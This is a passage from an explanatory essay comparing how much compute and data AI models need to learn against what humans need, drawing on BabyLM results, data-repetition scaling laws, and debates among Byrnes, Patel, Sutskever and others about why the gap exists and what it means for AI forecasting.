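| Total (FLOP) | 3e23 | 1e24 |

The 1e12 FLOP per token is 6 FLOP for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Learning from one token therefore took about a thousandth of the computation a brain performs in a second, but GPT-3 processed about 300 tokens for every second a person has lived by age 32.

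Cotra converted tokens to seconds of experience using human reading speed, about three tokens a second. At that rate, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens equal 100 billion seconds of reading, or 100 human lifetimes. On this basis, GPT-3 used about 300 times less computation than a person for each second of experience.

### Compute, data and energy

Compute efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per FLOP. Sample efficiency is how much it gains per unit of data or experience, and energy efficiency is how much it gains per joule.

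Training runs that exceed human lifetime compute are evidence only about compute efficiency. Grok 4 took 500 lifetimes of compute and still can't do most of the work people do. If Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is right, xAI's methods in 2025 were more than 500 times less compute-efficient than human learning for that whole range of skills. This doesn't show how data-efficient the methods were, because a model could match a person after 1e24 FLOP and still need a thousand times as much data if it did a thousandth as much computation on each piece.

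The language models of 2022 were already better than people at the narrower skill of predicting the next token of a text, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on LessWrong. Some of those models took less than one human lifetime of compute to train, which made them more compute-efficient than people at this task. They were much less sample-efficient, because they needed far more text than any person reads.

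Developers can also trade data efficiency against compute efficiency. EfficientZero V2, a system that plays Atari video games, builds an internal model of each game and uses it to try out possible moves. It needs only about two hours of real play per game, but it uses extra compute to plan and to review past play.

Energy efficiency depends heavily on hardware, so better chips would narrow the gap between models and people without any change in how models learn. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 5,600 kilowatt-hours over a billion seconds. Training with 1e24 FLOP on H100 chips at 40% of peak speed takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is about a million kilowatt-hours, nearly 200 times the brain's total.

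### How many words people and models learn from

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from recorded samples. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the upper limit for speech at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week since childhood might reach 400 million. Where adults talk little around children, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by age five.

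Researchers often use 100 million as a round number for the words a child has encountered by age 12 or 13. This is probably high, since extrapolating from recordings of children under four gives only tens of millions. The next table compares these estimates with the training data of three models, using the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of 100 million |
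|---|---|---|
| Child who hears little speech, to age 13 | 1.6e7 | 0.16 |
| Typical child to age 13, rounded up | 1e8 | 1 |
| Keen reader to age 20 | 4e8 | 4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2.3e11 | 2,300 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 1.2e13 | 120,000 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 2.7e13 | 270,000 |

Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The word count of its training text is an especially rough estimate because the text includes many languages and a lot of computer code.

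GPT-3's multiple in the table is much larger than Cotra's 100 lifetimes because her conversion assumes that a person takes in three tokens every second, day and night, for 32 years. That adds up to 3 billion tokens, more than five times the number of words Frank's keen reader has met by age 20. Her conversion is a reasonable way to turn text into time, but it understates how much more language GPT-3 received than a real person does.

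The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is right for the upper end of that range, but the difference is 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

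These ratios compare how much text models and people received. They would equal the gap in sample efficiency only if both had learned the same things, so a better test is to give a model about as much text as a child gets and see what it learns.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). The 2026 edition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

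The organisers provide a collection of text, though entrants may assemble their own. About 29 million of the 100 million words in the 2025 collection came from transcripts of conversations with children. The rest came mostly from children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and other dialogue. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the number of words a model may train on, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the collection.

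The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several years of such results. The best model, GPT-BERT from the 2024 challenge, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the majority answer of a group of adults is right 96% of the time.

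Models need surprisingly little text to learn common grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 2025 entries, trained on far less text, did about as well on the grammar benchmark BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens.

Model design also makes a large difference to how much text a model needs. On this test, a model with GPT-2's design, which predicts each word only from the words before it, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. A model that could also use the words after the one it was predicting scored 80% after training on 10 million.

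The models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first, to the front. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on tests of question formation, and more text didn't help. Children reach adult-like command of syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

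The models also understand language less well than people do. Every 2025 entry scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Another study presented at the 2025 workshop found that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at recognising when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant.

#### Results from 2026

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest-scoring model on the public Strict-Small leaderboard as of September 8, 2026. Qiushi Engine, the team's automated research system at Zhejiang University, designed the training method and ran the experiments. The model's overall score of 42.25 is not the percentage of English it knows, because it averages nine measures on different scales, two of which measure how closely the model behaves like human readers and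 learners.

After training on 10 million words, ten leading models had learned a fair amount of grammar but very little about how the world works. They scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, which tests grammar. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored 36% to 41%, when guessing would give 37.5%. On keeping track of objects as someone moves them between boxes, they scored 17% to 29%, when guessing among the five answers would give 20%.

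The 2026 grammar scores are also lower than GPT-BERT's. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. The limit on rereading is probably part of the reason, because Charpentier and colleagues found that more passes over the text improved the 2024 entries. Entrants now also have to do well on a wider range of tests.

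Even GPT-BERT's result was not a clean test of learning from 100 million words. A third of the model's training text came from Cosmopedia, which was generated by a much larger language model trained on a vast amount of text. Bazin and colleagues also point out that a model trained on the same text ten times gets more practice than a child who hears each sentence once. Both problems make models look more sample-efficient than they are.

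### Training on repeated text

Training a model repeatedly on the same text is the simplest way to use compute in place of data. Commercial developers need to know how much this helps because training compute is growing faster than the supply of good text.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the standard result, from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. Reading a text up to about four times is nearly as good as having that much new text. Further passes still help until about the sixteenth, and by the fortieth there is nothing left to gain. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with a formula for the amount of new text that the repeated text is worth:

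effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The effective amount of text can't exceed (1 + R\*) × U, however many times the model rereads it. The 2023 study estimated R\* at about 15, which gives a limit of about 16 times the distinct text. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) estimates R\* at 4.4 for ordinary models and 6.9 for models in which half the connections are switched off at any time during training. With the same formula, the limits would be 5.4 and 7.9 times.

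Models get worse if they are trained on the same text too many times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes training models of 300 million parameters on 200 million distinct tokens, about as much language as a teenager has heard. More passes over the text improved the models' predictions at first, but eventually the models began to memorise it and predicted new text less well.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for memorisation to the usual formula. Their results suggest that after a certain number of passes through the same text, a developer should spend extra compute on a larger model instead. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorisation harder, reduced the penalty by about 70%. The advice to train on all the text four times may not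 hold for the largest models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that it suits models of about 3 billion parameters with a moderate amount of text, and recommends fewer passes as models and datasets grow.

Larger models need less text to predict equally well, but the saving is limited. In the Chinchilla scaling laws, a model's error is the sum of separate terms for having too few parameters and too little data, and making the model bigger shrinks only the first term. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as one that divides its compute efficiently between size and data.

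If rereading reduces the amount of distinct text a model needs by a factor of 5 to 16, and making the model larger reduces it by at most a factor of 10, the two together could reduce it by a factor of 50 to 160. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the gains multiply fully and that formulas fitted to existing models hold far outside the tested range. Even with that reduction, GPT-3 would need at least 14 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

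### Whether the comparison is fair

#### What children see and do

Word counts leave out most of a child's experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates how much information reaches the brain from the eyes by age 12. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The essay adds only 20% for the second eye, because the two eyes see much the same thing. Over 200 million waking seconds this gives

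1e6 × 10 × 1.2 × 2e8 = 2.4e15 bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6e14 bits, after allowing for how predictable text is. Measured in bits, the child has received about 15 times more data than the model, although the model has processed about 300,000 times as many words.

Neither number is a good measure of useful experience. Most of what a child sees each day resembles what it saw the day before. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, pointed out that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are generally as intelligent as anyone else. If human learning looked efficient only because people take in so much visual data, they should learn much less. Byrnes added that a comparison that counts the child's vision should also count the images used to train a model.

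Children also act on the world and get responses to what they say. So far, imitating this hasn't helped small models much. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 image track beat the organisers' baseline models, and the only new entry in 2025 did worse than the baselines. In 2025 the organisers also let models learn from a larger teacher model's feedback, but Charpentier and colleagues found that scores were generally higher in the Strict track, which had no teacher. These results don't show that images and feedback are unimportant for children, because researchers may not yet know how to use them well.

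#### What models learn that people don't

A frontier model learns far more facts than any person. It can answer questions about medicine, tax law and medieval history in dozens of languages, and some of its trillions of training tokens went into learning those subjects and languages. Dividing the model's token count by a child's therefore overstates how much more text the model needed to learn what the child knows.

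Nobody has measured how much text a current model would need to learn only what an educated adult knows. The BabyLM results suggest that the breadth of what models learn can't fully explain why they need more text than people do, because models trained on as many words as a child encounters learn less than the child does.

Measuring the data needed to add one more skill to a trained model avoids this problem. Patel says AI developers pay experts to produce examples and marking schemes for tasks as specific as converting old documents into polished Word files. Each skill takes the work of at least hundreds of experts. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. These numbers are rough, but they suggest a large gap in learning efficiency even for models that are already broadly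 trained.

#### Learning from examples in the prompt

Trained models can also learn without any change to their parameters. If a user puts a few examples of an unfamiliar task in the prompt, the model can often work out the pattern and apply it to a new case. A current model can pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. The model normally loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

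This is probably the fairest comparison with an adult learning something new, since the adult draws on years of earlier learning and the model on trillions of words of training data. On tasks that resemble their training data and fit in a prompt, models may be nearly as sample-efficient as people, or equally so.

But models acquire this ability only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of BabyLM's tests with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from prompts. They cite earlier research in which the necessary attention mechanisms developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 2 to 4 billion words. A child has heard one-twentieth to one-fortieth as many words by age 13. As Frank notes, children can learn the rules of a new board game long before that age, even if they have heard relatively little speech.

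### How large the gap is for different tasks

The next table gives rough estimates of how much more data or experience machines need than people. The estimates are for methods already used, so a better method might need much less.

| Task | Human experience | Machine experience | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern explained in a prompt | one or a few examples | one or a few examples | little or none |
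| Atari games | about 2 hours each | about 2 hours each | none in 15 of 26 games |
| Common English grammar | 50 million words | several hundred million words | about 10 |
| Driving, counting earlier life | 90,000 waking hours | millions of hours or more | 100 to several thousand |
| StarCraft at a high level | a few years | 13,300 years | several thousand |
| Broad language ability | 100 to 400 million words | 200 billion words or more | 1,000 to 100,000 |

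The grammar row relies on a guess that scores would keep rising at the same rate with more text. GPT-BERT gained five points on BLiMP when its text increased from 10 to 100 million words. At that rate, a model would match an individual adult after about 600 million words, though the best models may also need several passes over the text.

On Atari games, EfficientZero V2 varied widely in how it compared with a human player. It scored about 23,000 points to the human's 2,000 in Demon Attack, but 100 to about 70,000 in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and players have to explore. Machines can learn from as little experience as people when a game gives frequent feedback, but they fail almost completely when feedback is rare.

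*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates AlphaStar's StarCraft experience from the number of training machines, their speed and the 44 days they ran. The total is 13,300 years, or about 400 lifetimes of 32 years. That is far fewer than the 10,000 lifetimes in Cotra's report, but still thousands of times more experience than a strong human player needs.

The driving estimate depends on what counts as practice. A teenager needs perhaps 20 hours of driving practice, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which would take 8 million hours at 25 miles an hour. That is 400,000 times the teenager's driving practice, but only about 90 times the teenager's waking life. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at the same speed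 is several thousand times the teenager's waking life. The companies may not train on every mile, but both also train on simulated driving.

Byrnes argues that people would still have the advantage in a fair test, because no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring varied environments and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author partly disagrees, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience, but nobody has tried either experiment.

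The range for broad language ability is wide because researchers have tested models trained on about as much text as a child encounters and models at the scale of GPT-3 and above, but have rarely compared models with people at scales in between. GPT-3 was trained on 600 times as many words as a keen reader encounters by age 20 and was still less competent than an adult at many tasks, so the gap for 2020 methods was probably at least 1,000-fold. The 270,000-fold difference between Qwen 3 and a 13-year-old overstates the gap, because much of Qwen 3's text taught it things that no 13-year-old knows.

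## Competing explanations of the efficiency gap

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why models learn less efficiently than people. Evolution may have done much of the learning before a child is born. The brain may use a better learning algorithm, or it may do far more computation than 1e15 FLOP/s. Developers may train models on the wrong tasks, or build models that are too small. Several of these could be true at once, and they have very different implications for how suddenly AI could improve. Counting one brain's computation also leaves out what people learn from teaching and culture, but models get much of that from their training text.

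### Evolution did much of the learning

A child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a model starts training with random parameters. If much of human intelligence comes from evolution, the lifetime figure omits most of the computation that produced it. Cotra estimates that evolution used 1e41 FLOP, which is 1e17 times the lifetime figure.

Scott Alexander suggested this as the reason the lifetime anchor was too low. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving AI, made a related point on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned to do so from experience. Karpathy described pretraining as a crude, practical substitute for what evolution gives an animal.

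If evolution explains the efficiency gap, people should have the biggest advantage over machines in skills their ancestors needed. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that he thinks there is a strong case for this in vision, hearing and movement (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age has spent most of its life at home and seen little variety.

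People rely heavily on what they already know when they play a new video game. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple platform game so that players could no longer tell objects, ladders and hazards apart by sight. Players took under 2 minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered one. A learning program that had never used most of those cues was largely unaffected. The experiment can't show how much of the players' knowledge came from evolution, because they had also spent years learning about objects.

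#### The size of the genome

The main objection is that the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3e9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6e9 bits = 750 megabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes this argument using a genome size of 3 gigabytes, which assumes one byte per base pair. Each base pair needs only two bits, so the genome fits in about 750 megabytes, which makes the argument stronger. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 500 times the size of the genome. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or 17,000 to 170,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one individually.

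However, a small amount of information can take a long search to find. The code for a six-digit safe takes only 20 bits to write down, but a thief might have to try a million codes. The genome is too small to hold a set of trained parameters, but it could still hold a design that took an enormous search to discover, such as the brain's general layout, its rules for changing synapses, or the drives that steer a child toward what is worth learning.

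Patel finds the last of these plausible, after an interview in which the researcher Adam Marblestone argued that the most important thing to evolve was the brain's built-in goals for learning. Sutskever gave the example of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Emotions may act as an inherited judgement of how well things are going, one simple enough that it could easily fit in the genome.

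Atari games provide some support for this. Agent57, a DeepMind system that was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a well-known benchmark, including those where points are rare. It needed far more play than a person does, so curiosity helped it explore but did not make it learn as quickly as people do.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Patel argues that even if pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, a pretrained model should then learn new skills about as easily as an educated adult does. In practice, developers still need hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill. Sutskever points out that people also learn mathematics and programming well, although both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

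People may learn mathematics by reusing older abilities, such as a sense of space or a capacity for language. But an inherited ability that helps people learn subjects none of their ancestors studied is close to a general method of learning. The brain's advantage could then be a better learning algorithm that evolution produced.

### The brain uses a better learning algorithm

Sutskever prefers this explanation. He told Patel that success in such recent subjects suggests people "might just have better machine learning, period". He said he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them openly. Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the data gap. He thinks people are on a different scaling curve, meaning that their skill grows with experience in a way that today's models would never match, even if developers made them larger or trained them longer.

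If an undiscovered algorithm explains the gap, someone should eventually be able to build a system that learns many kinds of skills from about as much experience as a person gets, and it might need only modest compute. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, has made the most detailed case that the lifetime anchor may still hold for AI that learns as the brain does.

#### Byrnes's case for the lifetime anchor

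In 2021 Byrnes considered what would follow if human intelligence came from a fairly simple learning algorithm, very different from deep learning, that researchers would one day work out. He didn't fully endorse these assumptions, but if they hold, Cotra's main reasons for giving the lifetime hypothesis only a 5% probability no longer apply. Her evidence about how much data models need came from another kind of algorithm, and companies could not have built a cheap transformative model with an algorithm that nobody knew.

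Byrnes also rejected Cotra's 1,000-fold allowance for inefficiency. He expected engineers to need less compute than the brain, because they could replace some of its roundabout biological mechanisms with direct calculations. He put the probability that training would cost less than $10 million above 25%.

Byrnes thought it equally plausible that less than ten years would pass between understanding the algorithm and using it on an industrial scale. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed three to six years for the new algorithm, since it could use existing chips, money and expertise. Extrapolating from AlphaStar, he estimated that a run of 1e24 FLOP would take about 140 days, and thought one or two full runs might be enough.

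His more recent estimate is much lower. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guessed that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so this comes to 2e22 FLOP or less, at most a fiftieth of the lifetime figure. Ten H100 chips running at 40% of their peak could do that much computation in two months, at a cost of about $28,000. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks on hardware like that.

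He bases this mostly on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is made up of about 100 million similar units. The same basic structure learns vision, language, movement and planning. Human brains also changed fairly little after the split from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and computers without any new brain design. And deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created their own, which a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do.

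The genome's size is also part of this argument, because the brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. But 750 megabytes is far larger than the code that trains a language model, so the brain's algorithm could still be much more complicated than anything researchers now use.

Byrnes defended this position again in 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* partly answers people who expect any new approach to need years of small improvements, as language models did. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July, he said that these improvements come from language models' dependence on data and compute, so they are weak evidence about brain-like AI. He also clarified that his low compute estimate depends mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and much less on how little data people need.

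Byrnes still believes that language models will never be able to work things out over long periods as people can, though he finds it hard to say exactly which tasks this will prevent them from doing. That makes his view hard to test, because an impressive result in mathematics or programming contradicts it only if he said beforehand that language models could not produce it.

#### Why nobody has found the algorithm

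Many companies would pay enormous sums for such an algorithm, and researchers have studied the brain for decades. Byrnes accepts that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered long after they become possible, but he cites exceptions such as the wheeled suitcase. He also points to the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

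AI might help find the algorithm. Byrnes expects language models to help in that search only as tools, like programming software and search engines, but the models' recent results in mathematics suggest they could do more.

It is also unclear how different the algorithm would have to be. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. The missing invention might then be a change on the scale of the Transformer or reasoning training, each of which the industry adopted within a few years.

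Some AI methods already learn from less experience by practising inside a learned model of their environment. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside that model. It was the first system to learn to obtain diamonds without playing the real game, and it did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. But this kind of practice takes extra compute. If the brain's advantage comes from something similar, an AI version could need only as much data as a human and still take too much compute to train on a gaming card.

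### The brain does far more computation

If matching the brain takes more than 5e17 FLOP/s, no publicly known training run has used a human lifetime of compute, and there might be no gap in compute efficiency to explain. Sutskever also raised the possibility that neurons do more computation than people think. He believes that engineers can reproduce human learning, but said it would be harder if this is true and the extra computation matters.

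Beniaguev and colleagues published some evidence for this in 2021, when they trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and needed five to eight layers to do it well. Carlsmith's central estimate assumes only 1 to 10 FLOP for each signal at a synapse. If every neuron does the work of a small deep network, the brain's total compute could be much higher than that estimate.

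However, the simulation may include a lot of detail that has no effect on what the brain can do. An accurate physical model of a transistor can have more than 20 parameters, but inside a computer the transistor is just a switch. The experiment also didn't test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate a small artificial network. It might take many, but that wouldn't show that artificial networks are more powerful than brains.

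Physics makes the highest estimates of the brain's compute unlikely. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3e-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7e21 erasures per second. A brain doing the equivalent of 1e21 FLOP/s would have energy for only about seven erasures per FLOP, even if it wasted none, and real cells waste a great deal. This limit is not quite conclusive, because a computer might need many steps to reproduce something that a cell does in a single physical process.

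The abilities of current models are further evidence against a very high estimate of the brain's compute. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second performs about 2e14 FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate. If a model of about that size can do advanced mathematics, this kind of thinking doesn't require 1e18 FLOP/s. Vision and movement might still require more, and machines remain much weaker at physical work.

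Extra computation also can't explain the data gap by itself. A brain that did 1e18 FLOP/s could in principle process each experience much more thoroughly, and so need fewer experiences. But developers who try this with current methods soon stop seeing gains, because a model that rereads the same text too often begins to memorise it. So even with the extra computation, the brain would need a better learning algorithm than the ones developers use.

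### Models practise the wrong tasks

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text that someone else wrote. It never has to choose a goal, carry out a week-long plan or recover from its own mistakes. This could explain why models have such broad knowledge but struggle with long tasks. If so, reinforcement learning on realistic tasks should narrow the gap without a new kind of network.

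Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will finish about once in 1e20 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. The model could already take each step correctly some of the time, but before the training it would have looked incapable of the task.

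The objection is that reinforcement learning is itself a very inefficient way to learn. In basic reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of actions before it gets a score for its final answer, and it then has to learn from that score which actions were good. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information, while each token in pretraining provides up to about 4 bits. Karpathy complained of the same problem to Patel in 2025.

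Sutskever thinks better value functions would help. A value function estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Sutskever doesn't think this would close the gap, though, because a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

Sutskever's deeper worry is that the training doesn't transfer. He compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks current models are like the first student, partly because companies design their training tasks with benchmarks in mind. He also suggests, less seriously, that reinforcement learning may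 make models too narrowly focused.

Patel's evidence about training data fits this. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data: the model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so companies also need many examples from experts. This training can make a model very good at common office tasks without making it better at learning new ones.

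Poorly chosen training tasks therefore probably explain much of the difference between models' knowledge and the work they can complete. They are a weaker explanation for why models need so much data, since a model trained on the right task still needs far more practice than a person. Companies may not mind this, because they can train a model once on every public program and spread the cost over billions of uses, whereas a person can't read that much code before starting work as a programmer.

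### Current models are too small

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Patel puts the largest current models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is at least 20 times larger, and larger models learn more from each piece of data. A person gets a limited amount of experience in a lifetime, so evolution would have favored a large network. Developers have had plenty of text, so they have found it cheaper to train smaller models on more of it.

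Network size probably matters more in self-driving cars, where the model has to run on the car's own computer. A widely used Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses, though much of the brain has nothing to do with driving.

The main objection to explaining the gap by model size is Patel's calculation from the Chinchilla scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten. The gap is at least a thousandfold, so size can explain only a small part of it, unless very large models behave differently from those used to derive the laws.

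In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the writer Gwern proposes that the brain may be an extremely large network that learns in large, noisy steps. A network trained this way would perform badly for a long time and remember few details, but it might end up with solutions that work far beyond its training data. Gwern says an article on childhood amnesia, people's inability to remember their first years, prompted the idea. It combines the brain's size with a different way of training, so it is partly a proposal for a better algorithm.

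A direct test would take surprisingly little compute. A keen reader has met about 400 million words by the age of 20, or about 530 million tokens. Under the 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 1e14 parameters on that text once would take

6 × 1e14 × 5.3e8 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

That is about the same as GPT-3. Memory would be a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone would fill the memory of 2,500 H100 chips at two bytes each, and training would need several times more. The chips would also run less efficiently than usual with so little text to process. Even so, a large company could afford the experiment. If the model learned no more than a small one does from the same text, that would show that model size does not explain the efficiency gap.

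### What would happen if the gap closed

If the brain's advantage is an undiscovered algorithm, the hardware to run it already exists. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. A cluster of 200,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed could perform 1e24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the same chips could then run about 80,000 copies of the trained system at human speed.

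Training would take longer than a few hours if much of the learning has to happen in order, as when a student needs to understand multiplication before studying advanced algebra. Extra chips can't remove that constraint. It is also unknown whether several copies of a brain-like system could learn different things at once and then combine what they learned, as language models in effect do.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of further research, over zero to two calendar years. The AI 2027 forecast assumed millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes estimates, with little confidence, that the brain-like approach will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

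A comment on his essay gives the best case for a slower transition. The first working version of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient. If it needed 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, training would take about 1e27 FLOP, twice what Grok 4 took, and only the largest companies could afford it. They would probably combine the algorithm with language models to get useful results early. The commenter expects one of them to automate much of AI research with a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

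The commenter also used the game of Go to estimate how quickly a system would pass through the human range. Ten times more compute raised the playing strength of AlphaGo Zero and its successor by two to four standard deviations among human players. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman play, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times more compute. The commenter expects a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations at the point where AI matches top experts. If that rate applied to the whole gap, closing it would take about 40,000 times more compute.

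Byrnes answers that something specific would have to hold the new approach back for years, and he can't see what it would be. The commenter suggests it could be the time needed to make the algorithm itself more efficient. The history of language models supports the commenter on one point. According to MIT FutureTech, Gundlach and colleagues' research group, inventions whose advantage grows with compute, such as the Transformer, account for most of the efficiency gained over the past decade. If a brain-like algorithm behaved the same way, its advantage would first be obvious in large data centres. But Byrnes expects it to differ from language models in this respect.

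Progress should be more gradual if the brain does much more computation, because developers would have to wait for more and better chips. It should also be more gradual if they have to repeat much of evolution's work through large training runs. But if evolution's main contribution was a compact design or a set of drives, a researcher who worked it out could cause a sudden jump in progress, just as a new algorithm could. Training on better tasks would probably improve AI one kind of work at a time, though perhaps quickly.

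Gradual progress could also lead to a sudden jump later. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the large AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of learning efficiency. Models that learn inefficiently might be good enough at research to find a more efficient learning algorithm.

The next table lists observations that would help to tell the explanations apart.

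| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution did much of the learning | Built-in drives or knowledge of objects make models learn far faster | People keep as large an advantage in new subjects as in ancient skills |
| Better algorithm | A small system learns many skills from human amounts of experience | Existing methods steadily close the gap as developers scale them up |
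| More computation | Brain research shows that complex processing inside neurons is needed for learning | A system with an adult's full range of skills runs on less than 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Wrong tasks | Practice on some long tasks greatly improves performance on unrelated ones | Each new kind of work still needs its own experts and training |
| Too small | A brain-sized model learns much more than a small one from a person's amount of text | Extra size helps only as much as the scaling laws predict |

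Commercial success is poor evidence of which explanation is right, because a company can make a model useful by training it on enormous amounts of data. Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it becomes powerful, so the lack of impressive examples today is only weak evidence against his view. Small experiments would be more informative. Even without commercial value, a system running on a few chips that could read 100 million words and then learn a new board game from its rules, as a child can, would be strong evidence for a better algorithm.

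## What the result says about forecasting from compute

Cotra's forecast compared the compute transformative AI would require with the compute developers could afford each year. The lifetime anchor was one of six estimates of the requirement and had 5% of the weight, so dropping it would barely change her dates. Its failure matters more if it shows that a brain's computation is no guide to a machine's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that argument in 2021, when the largest training runs were just reaching the lifetime figure.

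### Yudkowsky's objection

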